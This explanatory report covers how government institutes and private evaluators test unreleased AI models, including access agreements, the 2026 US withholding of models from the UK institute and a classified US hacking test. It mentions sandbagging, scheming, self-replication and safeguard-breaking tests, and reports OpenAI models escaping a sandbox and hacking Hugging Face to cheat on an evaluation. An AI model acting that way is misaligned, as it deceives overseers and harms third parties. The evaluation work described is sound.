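# How Governments and Independent Evaluators Test Unreleased AI Models: Access, Security and Publication

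## Who tests AI models before release, and why

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so a model that counted as frontier in 2024 no longer does in December 2026. A handful of companies train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A model's developer, the company that trains it, also decides whether and when to release it. An unreleased model is one the public cannot yet use, though the developer's staff and selected partners may already rely on it every day.

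Developers test their own models. Since late 2023, some have also allowed testing before release by government institutes, chiefly in Britain and the United States, and by a few private organisations. People in the field call this pre-deployment evaluation.

AI models need testing because nobody can tell from a model's design what it can do or how it will behave. Engineers train it on enormous amounts of data and then have to try it to find out what they have made. The methods for keeping a model in check afterwards are also unreliable. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), briefed the prime minister on the growing risks in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute believes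 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation is a structured test in which the evaluator gives a model a series of tasks or situations, records what it does, and scores the results. The meaning of the score depends on which of three things the evaluator set out to measure.

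Most public attention goes to dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a company's network, helping someone make a biological weapon, or keeping itself running without human permission. The AI Security Institute's research areas include cyber attacks and autonomy, a category in which it places doing AI research, self-replication, manipulating people and evading control. Some of these abilities have grown quickly. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the success rate on its self-replication tests at 5% in 2023 and 60% in 2025.

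Evaluators test for unwanted behaviour separately from capability, because a model may be able to deceive its users but never do so. They create a situation in which the model could gain by misbehaving, and observe whether it lies, ignores an instruction or works around a restriction.

Testers also attack the safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and monitoring that keep users from getting dangerous help. They reword or disguise forbidden requests and record how much effort it takes to get through. By December 2025 the institute had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested, though some safeguards held up much better than others.

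*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a test of hacking ability on a cyber range, a simulated company network that testers build for a model to attack. AISI built Zero Energy as one of a series of harder ranges, in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. An earlier range imitated a small, weakly defended company, and a model first beat it in April 2026. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network in every completed run without human help. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra made twelve runs.

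In that test, AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, no defenders were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The test therefore measured what the models can do, but provides little evidence of what an ordinary customer could get out of them. Finding that out would require a second test with the safeguards on.

In these tests, a model's success is also more conclusive than its failure. A model that breaks into the network has the ability to do so, but one that fails may have been limited by poor tools, too little time or a badly written prompt. It may also have underperformed deliberately, which evaluators call sandbagging. AISI found that models can sometimes do this when prompted to. For safeguards, failure is more conclusive than success, because one successful attack proves a weakness, while a week of failed attacks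 shows only that these testers did not find one in that time.

### Why the timing matters

Once a model is public, anyone with an account can test it, and academics, security researchers and rival companies can check each other's findings. But they test it with its safeguards on, and they may discover a danger only after someone has exploited it. A developer can patch or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights (the numbers that make up the model).

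Testing a model before release gives the developer more options for dealing with problems, such as strengthening a filter, restricting who gets the model, or delaying or cancelling the release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations, each of which a developer could in principle fix before release. But only people the developer admits can run or repeat these tests. The developer may also keep training or adjusting the model after the evaluation, in which case the released version differs from the one tested.

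Even a test before release can come too late to prevent harm. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment, used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to cheat on an evaluation, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) makes the general point that risks now emerge earlier, during development. An evaluation in the last weeks before launch can inform the decision to launch, but it can't prevent anything the model did inside the company in the months before.

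### The testers

AISI is the largest government evaluator for which figures are public. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* described it at its founding as the first state-backed organisation focused on advanced AI safety for the public interest, with a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In a statement on the UK Parliament website, the minister responsible said the new name better reflected the team's work, which had always concerned serious risks with security implications and had never centred on freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias.

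In mid-2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. Its parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), said in its July 2026 annual report that AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised an additional £120 million but did not say over what period, so the future annual budget is unclear. The parent department may also be changing. In September, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, was addressed to the AI minister at the Cabinet Office and a "Department for Business, Innovation Science and Trade". On 30 November, AISI's website still placed the institute within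 DSIT.

Its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is far smaller, although most of the leading developers are American. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and took its present name in autumn 2026, after the Trump administration adopted "super intelligence" as its term for all AI. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, the centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. The extra £120 million for AISI, which Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts to $161 million, would pay for CAISSI for sixteen years. The Commerce Department hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and dismissed him within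 days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of the parent institute has filled in, and staff have begun to report informally to the White House.

The European Commission's AI Office is responsible for testing in the European Union. It also enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. Stan counted 36 people in its evaluation unit in July 2026, days before the office gained legal powers to demand access to models. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up institutes similar to AISI, often with British help.

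Private evaluators work alongside these bodies. METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own, based on how long those tasks would take a skilled person. Apollo Research, which started in London, specialises in unwanted behaviour, above all scheming, where a model pursues aims that it hides from the people overseeing it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri name Apollo among the organisations that grew up around AISI and the British summit of 2023. Private evaluators can specialise in ways that a government institute with many duties may not be able to. But they have no official authority, and a developer can turn them away without explaining why.

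Government testing of frontier AI models is recent. In November 2023 the British government held its AI summit at Bletchley Park and founded AISI, which dates its first evaluations of frontier systems to the same month (AI Security Institute, 2025). The American institute followed. Both changed their names in 2025, and AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December. In 2026, Executive Order 14409 introduced a classified American threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face in July, and the AI Office's powers began on 2 August. In September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI, an interruption that lasted 17 days. President Trump also agreed a voluntary safety pact with the leading companies that month, and in October he announced the formation of a federal "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, 2026). On 30 November the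 British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international guardrails on AI, and AISI published the Zero Energy results the next day.

### Authority to obtain, to publish and to act

Secrecy causes most of the difficulty in this arrangement. An unreleased model is a trade secret. Its developer does not want competitors to learn what it can do or when it is coming, and wants even less for anyone to steal it. The government also has reasons to keep details of its testing secret. A detailed account of how a model got into a network would help attackers, and a published test soon stops working because developers can train on it, deliberately or not. The public will be affected by the model and wants to know what the testers found. All three interests are reasonable, but fully satisfying one would usually mean compromising another.

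ABC News compares AI testing with car safety testing. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, analyses the data, shares it with the public and sets national standards. A regulator that wants to test a car on sale can buy one. In AI, the authority to obtain a model, the authority to publish a finding and the authority to act on it are separate, and a tester may have one without the others.

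Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI cannot legally compel a company to share a model and depends on developers' goodwill, and that only legislation would change this. It does publish findings, including the Zero Energy results. In October 2026 the institute wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". When Burnham set out his guardrails a month later, he wanted governments and the public to hear about the risks and independent experts to check how developers manage them. Yet the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) presents the British part of this as a request for openness and an offer of AISI's help, both of which companies may decline.

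CAISI used to publish reports on the safety of certain AI systems but stopped, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why. An evaluator that doesn't publish its results may learn a great deal about a model without informing the public. Since August, the AI Office has had the legal power to demand access to models and seek fines from companies that refuse.

The three government evaluators' legal powers are poorly matched to their capacity to test models. AISI has over 100 technical staff but relies on developers to share models voluntarily, so it cannot test a model that a developer withholds. The evaluator with statutory powers had 36 people in its evaluation unit when those powers began, which limited how far it could use them. In September, the Commons committee wrote to the British government to ask whether voluntary commitments from developers remained sufficient after the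 Hugging Face attack, or whether it was considering additional statutory requirements.

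## Access by voluntary agreement

A government evaluator that cannot require developers to provide a model has to ask for it, as AISI has done since 2023. A developer first agrees in general terms to cooperate, usually in a memorandum of understanding, a signed statement of the parties' intentions that normally creates no legal duty. The developer then decides for each model what to share and when.

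For almost three years, the leading developers mostly agreed to provide access. In summer 2026, AISI was receiving models before release from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described its coverage as nearly complete in an interview with Paul Sandle of Reuters. Within weeks, Anthropic had released a model without giving AISI prior access, and the White House had asked two of AISI's main suppliers to hold back new models.

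### From agreement to feedback

The agreement tends to be short and general, setting out the subjects on which the two sides will work together. Practical matters such as confidentiality may be covered in separate, unpublished contracts.

Before each release, the developer has to tell the evaluator that a model is coming, because outsiders don't know the launch schedule. The evaluator needs time to assign staff, find computing power and adapt its tests, so a developer could keep a promise of early access and still make it nearly useless by giving notice only a few days before launch.

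The developer then gives the testers access to the model. The version they receive varies, and the one ordinary customers use is often not enough. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that evaluators can measure what the model can do, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 press release from NIST, the American centre's parent institute.

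The testing window runs from that moment until launch, and the developer decides when both happen. Some useful work can be done in a very short window. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times profile of AISI's testers, describes how they sent one model thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe for a lethal mixture, and how they got hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. But a team that has found nothing after six hours has learned very little, so a short window limits testing most when the safeguards are good.

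Finally, the testers tell the developer what they found, and the developer decides what to do about it. This step gives companies a practical reason to take part, because they can fix a weakness before launch instead of having a stranger find it afterwards. Whittaker records in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported in October 2025 on voluntary work with the British and American institutes to test and strengthen their safeguards. AISI said the work was meant to inform governments about the risks and help developers make their systems more secure. A developer can also launch without fixing a weakness, since the published terms of these agreements don't require it to wait for the results or act on them.

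### The American agreements

The American centre signed its first agreements in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced a memorandum with Anthropic and another with OpenAI. Each set up a framework for the institute to receive the company's "major new models" before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also research how to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding.

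These agreements were part of the Biden administration's AI policy, and it was unclear whether they would outlast it. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the centre was expected to shift from AI safety to speeding up AI under President Trump. But the centre kept testing, and published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

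On 5 May 2026 the centre, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the older partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios reported that a spokesperson had confirmed the work with Anthropic and OpenAI was continuing under updated memoranda. So five developers had agreements with the centre. The agreements did not depend on Executive Order 14409, which set up a separate classified test.

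The 2024 announcement was about safety research, while the 2026 one was about national security and listed a clear understanding of international AI competition among the benefits to the government. Under the 2026 agreements, the centre can test models before and after release, including in classified settings. Experts from other agencies may take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that works on AI and national security. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that developers had not yet released.

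Important terms of the agreements remain unknown. The 2024 announcement does not define a "major" new model, so a developer could treat an upgrade as minor. Neither announcement gives a notice period, a minimum testing time or a consequence for a developer that withholds a model. The 30-day access period mentioned in accounts of American testing comes from the executive order. The wording on access also changed. In 2024 the institute was to "receive access" to major new models, while NIST wrote in 2026 that the agreements "enable" evaluation before release. The difference may be only in the wording, but it would also fit an agreement that permits testing without guaranteeing access. Jackson's description of the memoranda as non-binding covers only the 2024 versions. The 2026 announcement does not state the legal status of the new ones, although it calls the resulting product improvements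 voluntary.

Developers made these agreements with a testing centre in the Commerce Department, but its staff now also report informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). When a company shares a model with the centre, the findings may therefore also reach the president's staff.

### The British memoranda

Britain has published the full text of the memoranda that its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology signed with three developers. The memoranda commit the parties to little, and only a small part of each is about testing.

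The earliest is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), which the technology secretary and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed on 13 February 2025. In it, the department and Anthropic agree to continue their research collaboration through AISI to understand the capabilities and security risks of AI systems and to reduce those risks. It does not mention access to unreleased models. Most of it is about using AI in public services, scientific research and the wider economy.

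DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), which followed in July, is looser still. The cooperation "may include" expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with AISI, with a new programme for sharing technical information, joint safety research and work on safeguards. The memorandum does not specify when OpenAI will tell AISI about a model or how it will deliver one.

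Google DeepMind made the most extensive commitments. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), published in December 2025, the company undertakes to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" and to exchange information on signs of accelerating progress, economic effects and new security risks. The memorandum runs for 36 months from the last signature, so into late 2028. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), written for the company, presents it as an expansion of an existing partnership on basic security and safety research. The memorandum does not define "priority", which could mean that AISI gets a model before other outside testers, before customers, or sooner than it would have otherwise.

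All three documents describe themselves as voluntary and not legally binding. They are also "without prejudice" to any binding agreements, which means they do not affect any that exist, such as a confidentiality contract or a detailed access agreement between AISI and a developer. The phrase is standard legal caution and is not evidence that either exists.

AISI added a fourth large company, Microsoft, in May 2026. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes joint work on methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and on how conversational AI affects people in sensitive situations. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the same work and also announces the company's agreement with the US center.

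In 2024 the British institute also agreed with its American counterpart to test advanced models jointly, exchange staff and share research. According to AISI, they also agreed to share access to models. British evaluators then had reason to see the US government as a second route to American models, but by September 2026 it was obstructing their access.

### The withholding of September and October 2026

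Some months earlier, the US government had begun to control who could use the most capable American models. In June it temporarily barred foreign users from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after the Commerce Department raised concerns that people could bypass the models' safeguards. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

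On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and supplied it only to approved partners, which did not include AISI. The Financial Times first reported the story and found that comparable American organisations had received the model, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that this was the first time Anthropic had released a model without first submitting it to AISI. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that only a set of US organisations could have the model for now, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad. The Cabinet Office responded that AISI was still collaborating closely with Anthropic.

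Three weeks later, on 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. President Trump and Burnham met at the United Nations in New York the same day.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, that the developers were American companies, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Neither company would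 comment.

The stated reason makes sense for a model that is good at finding security flaws. If American agencies get it first, they can look for and fix weaknesses in their own networks before anyone else has the tool. The argument is weaker for AISI, a government body in an allied country that tests a small number of models under controlled conditions, because giving AISI a model does not put it on the market. Once a model is on sale, withholding it from British testers does little to protect American networks, since other people can already use it.

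On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped its objection after Narayan lobbied behind the scenes. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, said this would allow American developers to give Britain early access without running afoul of the administration. Reuters could not immediately get comment from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic, so the first accounts of the reversal all relied on the Telegraph's report.

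Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is exactly the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. The interruption may have been longer, because the White House had made its request before Politico heard of it. The news reports do not give the dates when the White House made or withdrew the request.

### Which models AISI missed

There is no official list of the models that the request affected. The reports agree on the two companies and on "new models", but differ on other details.

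Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the request to Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the three models launched on 22 September. If that is right, AISI lost its chance to test them before release, and restoring access in October could not undo that. But all three were already out when the request became public, and the other accounts do not name them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), another Reuters story, refers only to new models. These three were probably affected, because they were the companies' newest releases at the time, but this is not established.

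Google DeepMind's position is also unclear. Politico named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the request, but *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarises a Telegraph report that AISI had also regained access to Google DeepMind's unreleased models. Either the White House had approached Google separately, or the Telegraph was describing a general permission covering every American developer.

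The sources disagree most about Mythos 5.1. Butcher writes that a White House order prompted Anthropic to restrict it. Stan, following Politico, treats it as a sign that Anthropic was already complying. Kelly treats it as a separate, earlier case and writes that Anthropic's refusal of the September request was the second time in a month that it declined to submit a model.

The dates are inconclusive. A request that became public on 24 September could have reached Anthropic before 1 September, and the official's remark about a policy for every new frontier model suggests that the idea was not new. But Jones reports that AISI tested OpenAI's Astra in the same week that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1. OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability "critical", so it was the kind of model that Washington would want to review first. Perhaps American agencies had already finished reviewing it. Otherwise, the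 policy was either not yet in force or not applied to OpenAI.

Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from the general public and, at first, from every organisation outside the United States. AISI was one of many foreign bodies without access, and hardly anyone in Britain could use the model. The September request, by contrast, singled out AISI, involved two companies, and applied to new models in general. AISI therefore stood to go without access to models that millions of people in Britain could use within days.

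### The case for and against relying on consent

Voluntary access can begin sooner than access required by law. AISI ran its first evaluations in the month it was founded, while the EU's AI Office had to wait until August 2026 for its powers to begin. Agreements are also easier to change than laws. The American centre renegotiated its older partnerships to suit a new administration, and NIST says the 2026 agreements are flexible enough to allow a quick response as AI advances. A statute that defined which models to test and how could be out of date within a year.

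Supporters can also argue that companies are more candid with a partner than with a regulator. Developers have given evaluators model versions without safeguards and technical access that no customer gets. A company that feared a fine might send lawyers to the meetings and hand over only what the law required. Some useful help, such as an engineer explaining over the phone why a test keeps crashing, is also hard to require by law. The evidence for this argument is suggestive at best, because the British and American institutes obtained deep access by consent but might have got just as much if they had also had legal powers. Tax inspectors and aviation regulators have such powers and still cooperate with the companies they oversee.

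The case against relying on a developer's consent is that the developer can withdraw it at any time, and in September 2026 the White House showed that a government can withdraw it too. It did not need to change a law or break a contract, and nothing in the published British memoranda gave AISI grounds for complaint. A minister's lobbying restored access, but Britain is a close ally with the best-funded institute of its kind, and a smaller country might have had to wait much longer.

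Seventeen days is also a long time when models are released so often. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 exactly three weeks apart. At that pace, a delay of two or three weeks can take up all the time available for testing before release. The White House presented its request as a matter of who went first, but whoever went second might not have time to test a model that was close to launch.

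Legal powers would have given Britain only limited help. AISI's main suppliers are American companies, and the US government can block access to their models, as it did in June when it barred foreign users from two models. If Britain required a company to submit a model and the US forbade it, the company would have to break one country's law or keep the model out of Britain. But a British law might have helped a developer resist an informal request from the US government. The developer could have told the White House that it legally had to let AISI test the model in order to sell it in Britain, which it could not say under a voluntary agreement.

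### British plans for a legal footing

British ministers have considered putting the institute on a statutory basis before. Under Keir Starmer, Burnham's predecessor, the technology secretary told large technology companies that a coming AI bill would focus on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* reports that the bill would also have made the institute an arm's-length body, part of the state but outside a minister's daily control. That change would have given AISI more independence, but AISI would still have needed a separate power to demand a model.

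AISI still had no such power in November 2026. Narayan had told Sandle in the summer that the government would "of course" look at regulation if it began to seem useful for keeping its view into frontier AI development. He said this before the White House request, when voluntary access was working well.

Two bills that came up in the autumn deal with other problems. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. It was due to reach Parliament on 8 September. As Jones describes it, the bill would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and require ministers to monitor technology that might lead to it and limit that technology's use. Such monitoring might well require some power to inspect models. But private member's bills like this one rarely become law without government support.

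The government's own measure was narrower. The Telegraph reported in October that Narayan would announce amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. He was due to give a speech the next day arguing that frontier developers could not be left to regulate themselves. According to Butcher, the amendments would tighten the rules on reporting AI-related security breaches for companies that run critical national infrastructure. This would give the government more information about attacks on power stations or hospitals, but would not give AISI a right to see a model before release.

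Ministers' public position therefore changed less than one might have expected after the events of September. By the end of November, neither AISI nor Burnham had asked for compulsory access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri draw a different lesson from the interruption. They accept that AISI can no longer take early access for granted, and want it to become useful in ways that depend less on access, such as helping British testing companies to grow and developing methods for verifying what AI systems do.

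## The American classified test of hacking ability

In September 2026, the White House asked developers to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, had already set out this sequence. Section 3 of the order describes a test of hacking ability alone, with a secret pass mark. After the test, the US government can examine a model before the developer's chosen partners receive it.

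### The clauses of Section 3

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the secretaries of the Treasury, war and homeland security 60 days to set up the test. The secretary of war was to act through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. The homeland security secretary was to act through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. All three secretaries had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST, CAISI's parent institute.

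Clause (a) directs the officials to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A benchmark is a set of tasks used to compare different models' scores. The officials must also decide how high a model has to score to count as a "covered frontier model", a term the order doesn't otherwise define. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer may learn its model's results but has no right to them.

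The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and Department of War officials. Read strictly, the sentence lets the director set the threshold but leaves open who applies it to each model. Most commentators take it to cover both. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) takes the same view, and objects to one official both setting and applying the standard. NIST helps design the process, but the director doesn't have to consult it about the determination, so the government's civilian AI testers have no guaranteed say in the result.

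Clause (b) calls for a voluntary framework that lets developers ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with the government to select "trusted partners", organisations that will receive the model early.

In return for access, the order promises developers that agencies will face "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. It leaves the actual terms to the framework. The order also states that it creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer whose secrets leaked would need a contract or some other law to sue. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those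 systems a target.

The order doesn't define trusted partners either, but their stated purpose is to support secure innovation and improve the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A power company that gets early access to a model that is good at hacking can use it to find and fix flaws in its own systems before attackers have a model as good. Another section of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that might need such help. Early access is also worth money, and the Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria for who qualifies, based on what an organisation does.

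### One model's path to release

A hypothetical developer has nearly finished a model that is good at finding software flaws. The developer plans to give it to a few banks and power companies on 31 March and to the public later. According to the order and press reports about the framework, the model would go through six steps.

1. The developer asks the government whether the model is likely to be covered. This step is optional, and nobody has to announce it.
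2. Government testers run the benchmark. The process is classified, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, advise developers to check whether their staff have the security clearances to take part.
3. The NSA director decides whether the model crosses the threshold. The threshold is secret, and the order doesn't require anyone to publish the decision. Nor does it require the developer's consent to the label, although the testers would need the developer's help to examine a model before release.
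4. The developer gives the government the model, on 1 March at the earliest. This is optional too. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework provides for high-security storage, detailed logs of who uses the model and limits on employees' access, and officials from several agencies take part in the review. The order doesn't provide for publishing what they find.
5. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners, who get the model on 31 March. Cooperation is optional on paper, and the selection can stay secret. When the government let a small group use Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June, it published neither their names nor its criteria, according to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit seeking the framework and related records.
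6. The developer releases the model to everyone. This is the only step that has to be public. The order attaches no date or condition to it and gives no agency the power to stop it.

The order counts the 30 days back from the moment when developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", though news stories often describe them as a review before public release, as O'Brien (2026) does in the Associated Press story *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. In the example, the government's 30 days end on 31 March, when the banks get the model, and the public might wait until May. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order sets no limit on the partner stage, so a model could in principle stay with the government and a few favoured companies indefinitely. The order also leaves unclear whether the government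 has to give up its access after the 30 days.

The clause sets a maximum of thirty days but no minimum, so a developer that offered two days would still comply with the wording. If a developer skipped the partner stage and released the model directly to the public, there would be no date from which to count back.

The order also leaves open whether other testers can have the model during the government's 30 days. Protect Democracy describes the government's access as exclusive. The order doesn't use that word, but it puts the government ahead of "other trusted partners", which suggests something close to it. AISI and private evaluators could test the model alongside the NSA unless access is exclusive, in which case they have to wait. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that it was unclear whether a foreign government could qualify as a trusted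 partner. It is unknown whether officials made the September request under the framework.

### The draft that Trump abandoned in May

The White House had planned to hold the signing of the order in the Oval Office on 21 May, with the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft present. It canceled the event about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on planes. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, trace the decision to a call that morning from David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly relayed industry fears that voluntary review would become licensing in practice, slow American companies down and let China overtake them. Trump told reporters he hadn't liked "certain aspects" of the order and didn't want to get in the way of America's lead.

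Politico obtained and published the seven-page draft, and PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026) describes its provisions. Section 3 was almost the same as in the order Trump signed twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. The draft already included the classified benchmark, the NSA director's decision, the trusted partners and the clause against licensing. The important difference was the length of government access, which the draft set at up to 90 days before release to trusted partners.

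Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who cite him, doubted that the government had enough testers to handle the queue. According to PPC Land, some critics worried that the draft could prevent companies from sharing models with allied countries that do their own safety testing. The shorter period reduced that problem but didn't solve it, as AISI found in September.

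Trump signed the new version without a ceremony. Fortune (2026) quotes a White House post from the same day: "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models". The post described the process as a voluntary way for companies to share their best hacking models, so that the government could secure critical infrastructure and strengthen its own defences.

### The ban on licensing and the pressure to take part

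Under clause (c), nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The clause is meant to reassure the companies Sacks was speaking for. Just Security argues that the president had little choice, because the order cites no statute that would let him impose such a requirement and courts would quickly block one without a legal basis.

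The clause prevents officials from using Section 3 to require a licence, but doesn't stop them from restricting a model under another law. The order's closing provisions preserve agencies' existing powers. Ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, against two Anthropic models.

Even before that, lawyers were advising companies to take the voluntary scheme seriously. Levi and colleagues, of the law firm Skadden, note that the order has no penalties for staying out, but warn that companies that do so may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting federal cybersecurity help or becoming trusted partners themselves. Another firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), expects that if most large developers join, others will judge the rest by whether they take part. A company whose model later helped criminals break into a hospital would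 then have to explain why it had skipped a test its competitors took.

Joining also has drawbacks. The Congressional Research Service expects that agencies may question participants more closely about how they designed and trained a model and about the results of their own attack tests. Ropes & Gray advises developers to study the terms protecting their intellectual property before they share anything. It adds that foreign developers may hesitate to submit a model to an American intelligence agency because their governments might object.

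OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how this pressure can work. On 26 June, two weeks after the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic, the company introduced the model but, at the administration's request, limited it to a small group of approved customers. OpenAI told O'Brien that it didn't think this kind of process should become "the long-term default". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) recounts that the administration cleared the model for a broad launch on 8 July. For those twelve days, access to the model was much like the trusted-partner stage, although the framework did not yet exist.

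The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the OpenAI announcement, makes much the same argument. OpenAI did agree to the limit, and nobody has shown that officials threatened it. But it had just seen its closest competitor take two new models offline on government orders, so it had good reason to think that refusing would hurt it. The scheme is still legally voluntary, but it's doubtful how much that means for a large American developer with a model that is good at hacking.

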